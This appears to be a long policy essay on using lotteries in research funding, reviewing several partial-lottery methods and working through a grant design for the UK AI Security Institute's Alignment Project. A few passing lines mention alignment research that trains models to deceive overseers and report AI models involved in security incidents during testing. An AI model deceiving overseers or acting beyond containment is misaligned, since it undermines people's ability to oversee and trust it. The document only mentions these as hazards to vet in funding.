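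Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a threshold draw, in which every proposal that passes review has the same chance of being funded. New Zealand and the British Academy use versions of it. An outstanding proposal can lose to one that barely passed. If sixty proposals pass and there is money for twenty, the best one has a two-in-three chance of getting nothing.

To avoid that, a funder can fund the top group of proposals outright and hold a draw among the next group, as Britain's Natural Environment Research Council does. It then has to justify two cutoffs, one between the certain winners and the lottery group and one between the lottery group and the rejected proposals.

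The draw can also come before anyone judges the proposals. A German foundation for university teaching has run its Freiraum programme this way since 2023. Applicants send an expression of interest of at most 1,500 characters. The foundation draws 500 of the eligible entries, and only those applicants write a full proposal, which reviewers then judge as usual.

*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 draw. Of 6,033 entries, 5,792 were eligible, and the foundation drew 500 of those, so each eligible entry had an 8.6% chance. The winners submitted 461 full proposals, and the foundation funded 152.

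The draw spared thousands of people the work of writing a full proposal, which took the applicant about 39 hours and collaborators another 33. Luebber and colleagues estimate that the whole process cost €4.2 million in working time, compared with €13.1 million for an ordinary competition in which everybody submits a full proposal at once. Most of that saving seems to come from the short first stage, which a funder could have without a draw. Many funders already ask for a short outline first and let reviewers choose among the outlines. If two reviewers had spent ten minutes each on every eligible entry, they would have used about 1,900 hours, compared with the roughly 33,000 hours that went into writing the 461 full proposals.

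Applicants and their collaborators reported spending almost 11 hours on each short entry. That comes to about 65,000 hours in total, twice as many as they spent on all the full proposals.

Drawing before review also limits how much reviewers can raise the quality of the funded projects. In 2024 they picked the best third of a random sample rather than the best 152 of all 5,792 entries. If the average review score has a reliability of 0.43 and quality follows a bell curve, the funded projects would be about 0.7 standard deviations better than the typical entry. Reviewing a full proposal from every applicant would have raised this to about 1.5, but reviewers would have had twelve times as much to read.

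The share of award holders who were women rose from 38% in 2022 to about 47% under the draw. But in 2022 the foundation had accepted proposals first-come, first-served, which favours people who can start writing immediately. The increase may come from ending that rule rather than from the draw.

Denmark's Villum Experiment gives its reviewers golden tickets. In its last two rounds, it has also held a lottery among expressions of interest, according to the Research on Research Institute's *‘Lottery First’ methods*. The foundation added this lottery because growing interest had pushed success rates down. Reviewers can't use a golden ticket on an idea that lost this first draw.

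A lottery-first scheme would give every school of alignment research the same chance at the first stage, which a hostile panel would not. But it would be as likely to reject a proposal for an idea that only one person has as a proposal for an idea that ten teams share.

### The Swiss method: drawing where ranks are uncertain

If the draw comes after review, the funder needs a rule for who enters. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, developed one from a statistical model in which each score has four parts:

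score = overall average + quality of the proposal + strictness of the reviewer + random error

A computer estimates all of these together from the whole panel's scores. A 4 from someone who usually gives 3s then counts for more than a 4 from someone who usually gives 5s. The model is Bayesian, so it starts from broad assumptions about how much proposals and reviewers vary and updates them with the scores. It produces a range of plausible values for each proposal's quality.

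From these ranges, the funder calculates each proposal's expected rank:

expected rank = 1 + the sum, over all rivals, of the probability that the rival is better

Suppose a proposal has two rivals, one with an 80% chance of being better and the other with a 45% chance. Its expected rank is 1 + 0.8 + 0.45 = 2.25. If the scores barely distinguish two proposals, their expected ranks will be almost equal, even when one has a slightly higher average score.

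The funder then counts down the list of expected ranks to the last proposal it can afford and sets the provisional funding line at that proposal's expected rank. Each proposal also has a credible interval, a range of ranks that contains its true rank with a stated probability. The funder funds a proposal if its whole interval is on the better side of the line, rejects it if the whole interval is on the worse side, and enters it in the draw if the interval crosses the line.

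Heyard and colleagues applied this method to the 79 fellowship proposals from the SNSF's February 2020 call that had reached discussion in its five panels. Only eight would have entered a draw, four in medicine and four in science and engineering. The medicine panel would have funded five proposals outright and drawn two more from its group of four. The science and engineering panel would have funded four outright and also drawn two. The humanities, social sciences and biology panels would not have needed a draw.

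Heyard and colleagues kept the draw small by using 50% intervals, which they call a "political choice" made because lotteries are controversial. In their model, a proposal's true rank is as likely to lie outside such an interval as inside it. A 90% interval would put many more proposals into the draw. The size of the draw therefore depends both on how well reviewers can tell proposals apart and on how large a lottery the funder is willing to defend.

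The intervals are also too narrow if reviewers influence each other. The fellowship panels met remotely, and members scored without seeing their colleagues' scores. If members instead vote after a discussion that has brought their views closer, the model treats their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

In a simulation with ten reviewers and fifty proposals, the method misplaced a typical proposal by about 1.9 ranks, compared with 2.1 for simple averages. The gain is small, and the simulated reviewers were unusually consistent. By a rough calculation, the reliability of a single review was about 0.8, compared with the 0.2 or so that is common among real funders.

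### MERIT: preparing for the worst case

*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) raises a difficulty for the Swiss reasoning. It proves that if a funder fully believes its statistical model, some fixed choice always does at least as well on average as any draw. This is because a draw between two proposals yields the average of their expected results, which can't be higher than the better of the two. A funder may still draw to be fair or to end a pointless debate, but it can't claim that, according to its own model, the draw picks better research.

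Their alternative, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), is for funders who don't trust any such model. The funder starts with a range of possible quality for each proposal, such as its lowest to highest review score. One proposal is clearly better than another if its entire range is higher, but if the ranges overlap, the funder treats their order as unknown. These comparisons are the only information MERIT uses from the scores.

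Many rankings will be consistent with the clear cases, and any of them could be the true one. For a given set of chances, one of these rankings is the least favourable to the funder, because under it the draw would be expected to pick the fewest of the truly best proposals. MERIT looks for the chances that make this worst result as good as possible:

choose p₁, …, pₙ to maximise the minimum, over all possible rankings, of the sum of pᵢ for the top k proposals

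Here pᵢ is the chance of proposal i, and k is the number of awards, so the chances add up to k.

Suppose a funder has two awards and four proposals. Proposal A's scores range from 7 to 9, B's from 4 to 8, and C's and D's from 4 to 6. A is clearly better than C and D, so it must be among the best two. The other place could belong to B, C or D. MERIT always funds A and gives each of the other three a one-third chance. Whatever the true ranking, the funder picks 1⅓ of the best two on average. If it funded A and B, which have the highest midpoints, it could only be sure of picking one.

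With thousands of proposals, there are too many possible rankings to check one by one. Goldberg and colleagues found a shortcut that takes less than five minutes on a laptop, even for more than 11,000 conference papers. A final step adjusts the chances so that no draw can fund a proposal while passing over a clearly better one, which can happen in an ordinary threshold draw.

A flaw in MERIT is that adding an award can lower a proposal's chance of being funded. In the example, A and B would each have a chance of one half if there were only one award, but with two awards B's chance falls to one third. The Swiss method has the same flaw. When Goldberg and colleagues reconstructed it with Swiss data from 2020, the chance of some proposals fell from 0.75 to 0.524 as the number of awards rose from 89 to 90. They offer a version of MERIT that prevents this but may do less well in the worst case.

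On the Swiss data, the two methods otherwise gave nearly the same result. MERIT put 3.4% of proposals into the draw, each with a 0.5 chance of selection, and the Swiss method put in 3.7%, each with a 0.54 chance. The methods differed more when the intervals were wide. In one test on NeurIPS papers, MERIT gave papers chances from 0.16 to 0.83, while the Swiss method gave every paper in its draw a 0.20 chance.

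The choice of interval could matter a lot in alignment. The earlier theoretical project, which reviewers from the takeover school score 8 and others score 3, has an average far below a funding line of 7. But if the funder uses the range from lowest to highest score, the project's interval of 3 to 8 overlaps those of proposals near the line, so MERIT could give it a chance. A serious drawback of such ranges is that they grow as the funder adds reviewers, so more evidence makes proposals look more uncertain. Goldberg and colleagues also suggest leaving out one reviewer at a time and using the range of the resulting averages. That range usually shrinks with more reviews, but for scores of 8, 3 and 3 it runs only from 3 to 5.5, which would exclude the project again.

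### The Clipped Linear Lottery: a chance that rises with the score

Most partial lotteries sort proposals into groups and give everyone in the lottery band the same chance. A small change in one score can then move a proposal into or out of the band and change its chance considerably. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, propose a gradual rule instead:

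chance = slope × score + intercept

If the result is below 0, the chance is 0, and if it is above 1, the chance is 1. The funder chooses the slope, which determines the intercept because the chances have to add up to the number of awards.

Suppose six proposals have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and there are three awards. With a slope of 2, the scores become 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.6. Adding an intercept of −0.8 gives 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. These are the proposals' chances of an award, except that the last becomes 0 because a chance can't be negative. The chances then add up to 3, the number of awards.

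A three-group lottery might instead fund the top proposal, draw two more from those scoring above 0.55, and reject the rest. Three proposals enter the draw, each with a 0.67 chance of being funded. Suppose one reviewer is a little more generous, which raises the fifth proposal's score from 0.5 to 0.56.

| Score | Three groups, before | Three groups, after | Clipped linear, before | Clipped linear, after |
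|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 0.5, then 0.56 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the three-group lottery, the fifth proposal's chance rises from 0 to 0.5, and its three rivals' chances each fall by 0.17. Under the gradual rule, its chance rises by about 0.1 and the others' chances each fall by about 0.02. Before the change, the selected proposals have the same expected total score under both lotteries, 2.3, compared with 2.4 if the funder took the top three.

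In general, the expected loss of score is at most k(1 − k/n)/(4 × slope), where n is the number of proposals. A flatter slope makes jumps smaller but the loss larger. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no rule that limits jumps equally well can have a much smaller worst-case loss.

A funder can choose a slope by deciding how large a lead in score it trusts. If one proposal leads another by more than 1/slope, either the higher-scoring one is certain to win or the lower-scoring one has no chance. A funder that would follow the scores once the lead reaches two marks on a ten-point scale should use a slope of 0.5 per mark. It should first check the result against real scores, because average scores at ICLR and NeurIPS cluster so tightly that a shallow slope would put almost every paper into the draw.

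In the table, the best proposal loses its certain award because the fifth-best improved, which may be hard to explain to applicants. The loss is small, but a funder that considers it unacceptable could fund its top few proposals outright and apply the rule to the rest. This would bring back a sharp boundary, though at a point where reviewers see a clear difference between proposals.

### How much a single review can change

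Goldberg and colleagues also tested how stable MERIT and the Swiss method are. They took real reviews, assumed that one proposal in ten wins, and searched for the one-point change in a single review that most altered the proposals' chances of winning. The table shows the largest resulting change for any one proposal.

| Reviews | MERIT | Swiss method |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss grant proposals | 0.47 | 0.92 |
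| ICLR 2025 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.32 | 0.63 |

These are worst cases, and most one-point changes probably matter much less. The test used leave-one-out ranges for both methods, so the right-hand column doesn't show how the Swiss method would perform with the SNSF's own intervals. MERIT can be less steady than the Swiss method. When a third of the NeurIPS papers won, its largest change was 0.85, compared with 0.59. An ordinary ranking can be worse than either method, because one point can take a proposal from certain rejection to certain success.

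With the Clipped Linear Lottery, a funder can work out in advance the most that a change in one review can affect a proposal's chance of funding. If a proposal has three reviews and the slope is 2, raising one review by 0.1 raises the average by 0.033 and the chance of funding by at most 0.067.

### Choosing a method

The Swiss method suits a panel whose reviewers each score many of the same proposals, because the model can then estimate how strict each reviewer is. It is a reasonable choice if the funder trusts the scoring scale and wants the size of the draw to depend on how uncertain the ranks are. If each reviewer scores only one proposal, the model can't adjust for strictness and the method loses much of its benefit.

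MERIT is better if the funder doubts that all reviewers use the scale the same way, or if uncertainty is so great that the funder can't defend any model of it. Reviewers from rival schools of alignment may well use the scale differently. But MERIT ignores how far apart two proposals are once their intervals overlap, and few applicants will be able to check the calculation.

The Clipped Linear Lottery is the natural choice for a funder that mainly fears one harsh or careless review will decide an award. It is also the easiest of the three to explain. But it uses reviewers' scores without correcting for bias, so a school of thought that gives lower scores to everything it dislikes will lower those proposals' chances.

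MERIT and the Clipped Linear Lottery both assume that every award costs the same, so a fund with grants of different sizes could hold separate draws for small and large ones. No one has shown that gradual chances reduce arguments among panelists, a question Goldberg and colleagues leave to future research.

### Making the draw

If every proposal has the same chance, staff can write the proposal numbers on slips of paper and pull them from a glass jar, as the SNSF does. If the chances differ, Goldberg and colleagues suggest systematic sampling, a method from the 1940s that requires only one random number.

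Staff lay the proposals end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its chance of being funded. In the example above, the first proposal occupies the line from 0 to 1, the second from 1 to 1.8, the third from 1.8 to 2.4, the fourth from 2.4 to 2.8 and the fifth from 2.8 to 3. Staff then draw a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.5, and fund the proposals at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, which are the first, second and fourth. This method always funds exactly three proposals, and every proposal has its assigned chance of winning.

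The order along the line affects which proposals can win together. Two neighbours whose chances add up to 1 or less cannot both win, as with the third and fourth proposals in the example. An alignment fund could use this to spread its awards by listing proposals from the same school side by side. It would have to fix the order before drawing the random number, because an official who knew the number could otherwise arrange the list to favour a particular proposal.

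For the same reason, the number should come from a source that nobody at the fund controls, such as a national lottery result on a date announced in advance. The fund can give the final list and the chances to an outside auditor before that date. Anyone with access to the list can then repeat the calculation.

### Extra entries, machine-written proposals and second draws

Applicants have the most reason to submit extra entries when the draw comes first. In Freiraum, each eligible entry had an 8.6% chance of being drawn. Had the rules allowed it, an applicant who submitted ten would have had a 59% chance of at least one being drawn. A limit of one entry per person would prevent this, but members of the same laboratory could still submit ten versions of one idea under ten names. The fund could also limit each group to one award per round and have staff check the entries in the lottery band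 for duplicates.

Resubmission has the same effect over time. In The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026), the neuroscientist Adrien Peyrache describes a Canadian panel that was discussing some applications for the fourth or fifth time. He and his colleagues want to use a lottery in a small programme of sleep research, partly to reduce strategic resubmission. But a draw could also encourage resubmission, since a proposal with a one-in-three chance per round has a 70% chance of winning within three rounds. A fund could let sound proposals that lose the draw re-enter once without a new review, which would at least save reviewers' time.

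Language models let people write extra entries with little effort. If a thousand people had each used one to send five more entries to Freiraum, each existing entry's chance of being drawn would have fallen from 8.6% to 4.6%. A threshold draw has some protection because reviewers read each proposal first, but fluent writing may make that screening less effective. If AI raised the share of British Academy applicants who pass its threshold from 60% to 90%, each passing applicant's chance in the draw would fall from about one in three to one in five, and the screening would exclude only 10% of applicants.

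UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, reports very high application volumes for some of its competitions and says generative AI raises questions about the integrity of review. It is unclear how much of the volume comes from AI. From October 2026, UKRI plans to work with research organisations to limit demand for some competitions, and to test letting its own staff reject weak applications early. For higher-risk awards, it will check applicants in person, for instance through interviews.

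Interviews would work well with a draw, because the fund would need to question only the winners. An interviewer could ask a winner to explain her method and why she rejected the alternatives. The interview should test only whether she understands her own proposal, because interviewers who may also reconsider its merit can overturn any draw result they dislike.

An official can abuse the draw more directly by repeating it after an unwelcome result. If a favoured proposal has a 40% chance and the official secretly repeats the draw once whenever it loses, its chance rises to 64%. The fund should therefore state beforehand that the first draw counts, and how it will replace a winner who withdraws or is found ineligible. With a randomly numbered list like New Zealand's, the next proposal in line can take the vacant place.

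Officials may also have a good reason to want a new draw, such as when the first one leaves out a whole school of research. If three of the ten proposals in a lottery band come from the takeover school and the fund can make four awards, there is a one-in-six chance that none of the three wins. A fund that could not accept that result should hold a separate draw for each school and set each school's budget before drawing.

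## A selection procedure for public alignment grants, worked through

A lottery is one step in a longer procedure, and the steps before it may matter more. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published most of the procedure it planned for the Alignment Project. That procedure included no lottery, but it is a good starting point for working out where one could go and how much difference it would make.

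### How the Alignment Project chose 60 proposals

The institute opened the fund on 30 July 2025 and took applications until 10 September. As AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains, applicants first sent an expression of interest. They had up to 500 words for the problem and their approach, 500 for what they would deliver and when, and 200 for the budget. Readers judged it on five criteria:

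- relevance to the fund's research priorities
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget
- innovation beyond incremental improvement
- actionability, meaning tangible outputs that others can use
- a team and budget likely to deliver the work

AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says applicants must pass all five criteria. A proposal with a 90% chance of passing each criterion has only a 59% chance of passing all of them, if the judgements are independent.

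The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assigned the first reading to experts it calls Research Sponsors, and shortlisted 101 applications. The sponsors then had three or four weeks to help these applicants sharpen their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sponsors could not sit on the final panel, to avoid what the institute calls "advocacy bias".

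The institute planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November. The science and technology ministry (DSIT) announced the 60 awards on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By then new partners had helped raise the budget from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The original budget would have paid for about 33 projects of that size, so nearly half of the grants may have depended on money added after the call opened.

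The institute and the ministry both promised a second round for summer 2026. The institute has since written on its page *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, but The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not mention research grants among the plans.

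### Most applicants lost at the first stage

The first stage eliminated about 700 of the 800 applications, or 87%, and the final stage eliminated 41. If the fund had drawn the 60 winners by lot from the 101 finalists, about 36 of the actual winners would still have won, and the 700 applications eliminated in the first stage would still have been rejected.

The first stage was also the quickest, with one week scheduled between the deadline and the results, compared with three to five weeks for assessing the finalists. The guidance doesn't give the number of readers per application. If two people each spent fifteen minutes on every application, 800 applications would take 400 hours, or ten people working full time for that week. If a single reading had a reliability of 0.2, only about a quarter of the applications shortlisted by two readers would be shortlisted again by two new ones.

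The institute divided the work differently for its earlier Systemic Safety Grants, which aimed to make society more resilient to AI risks. Two bodies within UKRI ran the review, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*.

| | Alignment Project | Systemic Safety Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Over 800 | Over 300 |
| First selection | Research Sponsors | More than 150 external reviewers |
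| Shortlisted | 101 (13%) | 82 (27%) |
| Final selection | Expert reviewers and a moderation board | An expert panel, then the institute |
| Funded | 60 (59% of the shortlist) | 20 (24% of the shortlist) |
| Largest usual grant | £1 million | £200,000 |

Both funds supported about 7% of applicants, but the institute's experts were most influential at the start of one competition and at the end of the other. A draw among finalists would have decided more in the Systemic Safety competition than in the other, because three quarters of its finalists were rejected. Nobody seems to have compared the results of the two procedures, so the table provides no evidence that either chose better projects.

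An alignment fund that wants to treat unusual ideas fairly should probably improve its first stage before it considers a lottery among finalists. It could have at least two people read each expression of interest, including one who works on the applicant's research agenda. It could also fill ten of its hundred shortlist places by drawing from applications on which the readers disagreed. If those ten scored as well as the others in the full review, the first stage would probably be discarding good proposals. After three rounds the fund would have 30 such applications, enough to detect a difference in scores of about half a standard deviation. The comparison would require only review scores, which are available within weeks.

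### An illustrative design

This illustrative design starts with 100 full proposals and £27 million, enough for 60 awards averaging £450,000. Three reviewers score each proposal, and staff rank the proposals by average score.

| Rank | Proposals | Awards | How the fund decides | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | 30 | 30 | By score | £13.5 million |
| 31–75 | 45 | 25 | By draw | £11.25 million |
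| 76–100 | 25 | 5 | Program officers choose, with written reasons | £2.25 million |

Each proposal in the lottery band has a 56% chance of being funded. The band is wide because the scores are weak evidence. If a single review has a reliability of 0.2 and scores follow a bell curve, the proposal ranked 30th has about a 79% chance of really being among the best 60, and the one ranked 75th has about a 40% chance. A real fund would set the band's boundaries from its own scores, using one of the methods in the previous section.

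Under the same assumptions, drawing 25 projects from the band, instead of taking its top 25, lowers their expected quality by about 0.17 standard deviations each. The officers' choices are riskier because they come from the lowest-ranked quarter. If the officers chose no better than chance, each of their five projects would be about 0.7 standard deviations worse than the project it displaced, and the five together would lower total quality by nearly as much as the 25 draws.

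Averaged over all 60 awards, the loss is about 0.13 standard deviations. It would be smaller if the finalists differed less than ordinary applicants do, which is likely after a strict first stage and several weeks of coaching. In return, the fund gets a randomised comparison and a few projects that reviewers undervalued, if its officers are good at spotting them. A funder that wants neither should follow the ranking.

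The officers should explain in their reasons what the reviewers missed, as the section on program officers recommends. An officer shouldn't choose a proposal she helped to write. The institute's rule against advocacy bias applies more strongly here, because she would be deciding without a panel. A colleague can make the decision and still ask her to explain the proposal.

Awards of unequal size complicate the budget. The Alignment Project's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If the costs in the band had a standard deviation of £250,000, the total cost of 25 drawn projects would typically be about £0.8 million above or below £11.25 million. The fund could put all 45 proposals in random order and pay for them until the money ran out. The number of drawn awards would then vary a little.

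A draw can also reward large requests. AISI told applicants that the size of a well-justified budget would not affect their chances. Under that rule, a £1 million request would have the same chance in a lottery as a £100,000 one, so reviewers have to cut inflated budgets before the draw.

### What to settle before the draw

A fund should settle any questions about hazards, effects on capabilities, competence and conflicts of interest before the draw, because a lottery is as likely to pick a dangerous project as a safe one. If the fund blocks a winner afterwards, it will look as though it disliked the result.

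Some alignment research could itself cause harm. A team might train a model to deceive its overseers in order to test ways of catching it, or publish new methods of attack. The Straits Times reports that models made by OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing in recent months, so a project that lets capable models act on a network needs a containment plan that somebody has checked. Average scores shouldn't be used to judge these risks, because high scores from two reviewers can easily hide a real danger spotted by a third. One specific objection should be enough to hold a proposal until a specialist has resolved it.

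It is harder to decide whether a project mainly makes models more capable, because the schools of thought disagree about what counts. None of the Alignment Project's five criteria directly covers this. According to AISI's *Grants*, the institute wanted its Challenge Fund, a separate scheme for smaller grants, to support research that would not happen without the money. Reviewers from both schools can try to judge whether a project meets that condition. A project to reduce hallucination might not meet it if developers already have a commercial reason to do the same work.

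The test doesn't address the stronger worry that a more competent model might be better at deceiving people. If any one reviewer could exclude a project on that ground, a reviewer worried about AI takeover could keep out most of the reliability school's work. A small group with members from both schools should decide these exclusions by majority vote and give written reasons.

Competence should mean that the team can carry out its proposed method. The Alignment Project invited researchers who had never considered alignment, but its fifth criterion asked for a track record. Reviewers could read that as a track record in alignment, which would exclude these newcomers. The fund did support some newcomers, or at least people known for other work. The AI Security Institute highlights a project by economists at Yale and MIT who apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI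 systems. Another economist can judge whether the team can do that, even without a view on whether it will make AI safer.

Conflicts of interest arise among funders as well as reviewers. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also belong to the coalition. The guidance allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria, so a company could in principle score a project designed to expose faults in its own models. DSIT quotes OpenAI's Mia Glaese as saying the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The teams' independence would be easier to trust if companies paid into a common budget and left the scoring to others.

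### Reviewing by research agenda

Reviewers from one school shouldn't score all the proposals from another, because averaging would hide which projects each school considers excellent. The Alignment Project already asks applicants to choose a research area. AISI's *Our priority research areas* groups the work under two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. The illustrative fund could rank proposals separately under each question.

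Suppose 60 of the 100 proposals address the first question and 40 the second.

| | Stopping dangerous actions | Designing systems that don't attempt them |
|---|---|---|
| Full proposals | 60 | 40 |
| Funded outright | 18 | 12 |
| Drawn from the lottery band | 15 of 27 | 10 of 18 |
| Chosen by program officers | 3 of 15 | 2 of 10 |
| Total awards | 36 | 24 |

Three reviewers from a proposal's own agenda score it. Giving every proposal a 9 wouldn't help their agenda, because its proposals compete only with each other. Reviewers who understand the theoretical project on what it means for a system to have a goal would give it its 8, but it would still have to beat other proposals in its agenda that might score just as well.

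A fourth reviewer from outside the agenda could check the parts of the proposal that don't depend on the agenda's assumptions, such as whether a proof is sound or whether the experiment would answer the stated question. Her score would not count toward the average. Without this check, researchers in an agenda with poor standards could keep approving each other's proposals.

Someone still has to decide how to divide the money among research agendas. If each agenda's share depends on its number of applications, its supporters can gain money by submitting more of them. If the share depends on the number of finalists, whoever runs the first stage decides it indirectly. It seems better for the fund's board to set the shares in the call for applications, explain them, and reconsider them each round. The shares will reflect the board's own preferences, but applicants will be able to see and dispute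 them.

A small school may not have enough reviewers. Three reviews for each of forty proposals makes 120 reviews, which would take 20 reviewers without conflicts of interest writing six each. UKRI plans wider use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. To remove the incentive to mark down rivals, the fund could split the forty proposals into two groups that compete separately, and have the applicants in each group review the other group's proposals. The scores an applicant gives would then have no effect on her own chance of funding, though she might still favour a friend.

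### Exploratory grants and large projects

For small exploratory grants, the fund can leave more to chance, because each bad choice wastes less money and a careful ranking may cost too much relative to the grant. Suppose it has a separate £3 million for 30 grants of £100,000 and receives 120 short applications. Two reviewers, at least one of whom works on the applicant's research agenda, decide only whether each project is sound and safe. If 75 pass, a draw among them gives each a 40% chance of funding. A winner with a promising result can apply for a larger grant, and reviewers seem less wary of new results than of new ideas.

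Such a scheme might take eight to ten weeks, judging by the plan for the institute's Challenge Fund, which offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000. AISI planned to shortlist applicants within two to four weeks, spend about two weeks improving each proposal, and decide within another four.

A draw suits large, compute-heavy projects poorly because there are few of them, they differ greatly in cost, and one award may use up the money for several ordinary projects. The fund could pay for short pilots first. With £6 million, it could give eight teams £150,000 each and then fund the three best at £1.6 million each. Reviewers would have some results when they chose, and could see how much computing power each method needs. The pilots would use a fifth of the budget and would not show effects that appear only in very large experiments. The panel would have to judge plans to study such effects without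 a pilot.

### The cost of slow decisions

The Alignment Project's timetable promised decisions 56 to 70 days after the deadline. The public announcement came after 163 days, although winners may have heard earlier. By 2031, UKRI hopes to make decisions in 90 days in competitions where researchers choose the topic, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026), and in 60 days in targeted calls, according to UWE Bristol.

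Delay especially harms research on current models, because developers replace them within months. The institute recommended projects of only four to six months. Suppose a study of a model stays useful for a year after the applicant writes the proposal. If she starts after two months and works for six, others have four months to use her results, but if she starts after five and a half, they have about two weeks.

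Theoretical work loses much less by waiting. A fund could therefore decide first on projects tied to current models and give reviewers more time for the rest. It should also let grantees switch to a newer model without another review. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears against milestones, so a milestone that names a model could hold up payment if the developer withdraws that model.

The draw saves little time because review and coaching take up nearly the whole timetable. The first reading eliminated 87% of applicants, and moving a week from coaching to this stage would double the time for it without delaying the decision.

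### What the fund could learn from its draw

In the illustrative design, chance divides 45 proposals into 25 winners and 20 losers. The fund could follow both groups and compare what the researchers achieve. With an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the smallest effect it could expect to find, in standard deviations, is

2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/20) = 0.84

An effect that large would put the average winner ahead of about 80% of the losers. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations is more plausible, and would put the average winner ahead of 62% of them. To detect it, the fund would need about 174 researchers in each group, which would take eight rounds with 25 winners and 20 losers per round.

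Applicants who lose the lottery but find money elsewhere make the effect harder to detect. If 40% of the losers carried out their projects anyway, with the same results, an effect of 0.84 would appear as about 0.5. The fund should record who found other money, but it can't drop them from the comparison, because they are probably the stronger applicants.

This comparison measures what a grant does for a researcher, as in New Zealand. To learn whether a lottery or a panel chooses better projects, a funder has to assign proposals at random to one method or the other. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a trial would take at a British health funder in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*. To have a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, the trial would need 132 funded projects chosen by each method. If one application in five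 is funded, that requires 660 applications per method, or 1,320 in all. A funder with 180 suitable applications a year would need 7.3 years to make the awards, and the effects on patients might not be known until about year 17.

Results in alignment could arrive sooner, since many projects are short and some have measurable targets. But the illustrative fund would make too few awards. If it randomly split the proposals in its lottery band in half, then chose from one half by draw and from the other by score, each method would produce 12 or 13 awards per round. Reaching 132 awards per method would take eleven rounds.

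Even then the trial would probably find nothing. Under the design's assumptions, following the scores within the band improves quality by only about 0.17 standard deviations. To detect that, the fund would need about 540 awards per method, or more than forty rounds. The effect is small because a lottery band is meant to collect proposals that reviewers can't separate well.

Some other questions can be answered sooner. Stafford and colleagues point out that the sample size depends on what the funder studies. In their example, a call with 100 applications involves 300 investigators and 400 reviews but only ten awards, so questions about reviewers or applicants are much easier to answer than questions about funded research.

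The illustrative fund could test in one round whether reviewers favour their own agenda by comparing the outside reviewer's score for each of the 100 proposals with the average score from reviewers inside the agenda. A hundred pairs are enough to detect a consistent gap of about 0.28 standard deviations of the differences. A gap would show that the choice of reviewer matters, but not who is right, because outside reviewers might have good reasons to be harsher.

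Stafford and colleagues also suggest shadow experiments, in which the funder makes its usual decisions and calculates what another method would have chosen. The institute could run a thousand simulated draws on its 101 finalists to see how the mix of topics or countries would have changed, without altering any awards. UKRI plans a similar test of AI reviewers, comparing what they would have concluded about past applications with the actual decisions.

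To detect effects on research, the fund has to pool its data. Merle Jacob, who reviewed the paper by Stafford and colleagues, warns that joint trials are rare because funders have different powers and legal systems, and suggests using several schemes at one funder. The exploratory grants above would add 30 winners and 45 losers per round. Combined with the main scheme, they would let the fund detect an effect of 0.3 in three rounds instead of eight, although a £100,000 grant may well have a smaller effect than a £450,000 one. The Canadian and Australian safety institutes already belong to the Alignment Project's coalition and could run their own draws.

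All the partners would have to agree on which outcome to measure, and when, before the first award, so that nobody can pick the most flattering measure afterwards. Stafford and colleagues guess that a trial like theirs might cost £1 million, which is nearly 4% of a £27 million round, or about two average grants.

### Signs of failure and what to do

Most faults in a selection procedure will show up long before the research results do, if the fund keeps the right records.

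| Sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| New readers choose a very different shortlist from the same applications | The first stage is too hasty or has too few readers | Add time and readers there first |
| One agenda's applications fall for two rounds in a row | Its researchers expect hostile reviewers | Ask past applicants why, publish success rates by agenda, and change the reviewers |
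| Requests drift towards the largest permitted grant | A large request has the same chance as a small one | Hold separate draws by size |
| Officers mostly choose from one agenda | Their own preferences decide | Give part of the money to officers from other agendas |
| A winner of the draw fails a safety check | The checks came too late | Fund the next project in the random order, and finish all checks before the next draw |
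| The band takes in nearly every finalist | Reviewers disagree too much to rank them | Get more reviews, or admit that the finalists are tied and draw from all of them |
| Decisions regularly miss the announced date | The timetable has no slack | Shorten the coaching, or spread deadlines over the year |

Applicants can also report faults, but only if they know why they lost. The Alignment Project gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback, which is understandable with about 700 rejections at the first stage. It could still tell each applicant which of the five criteria their application failed. An applicant who failed on relevance because a reader misunderstood her topic could then say so.

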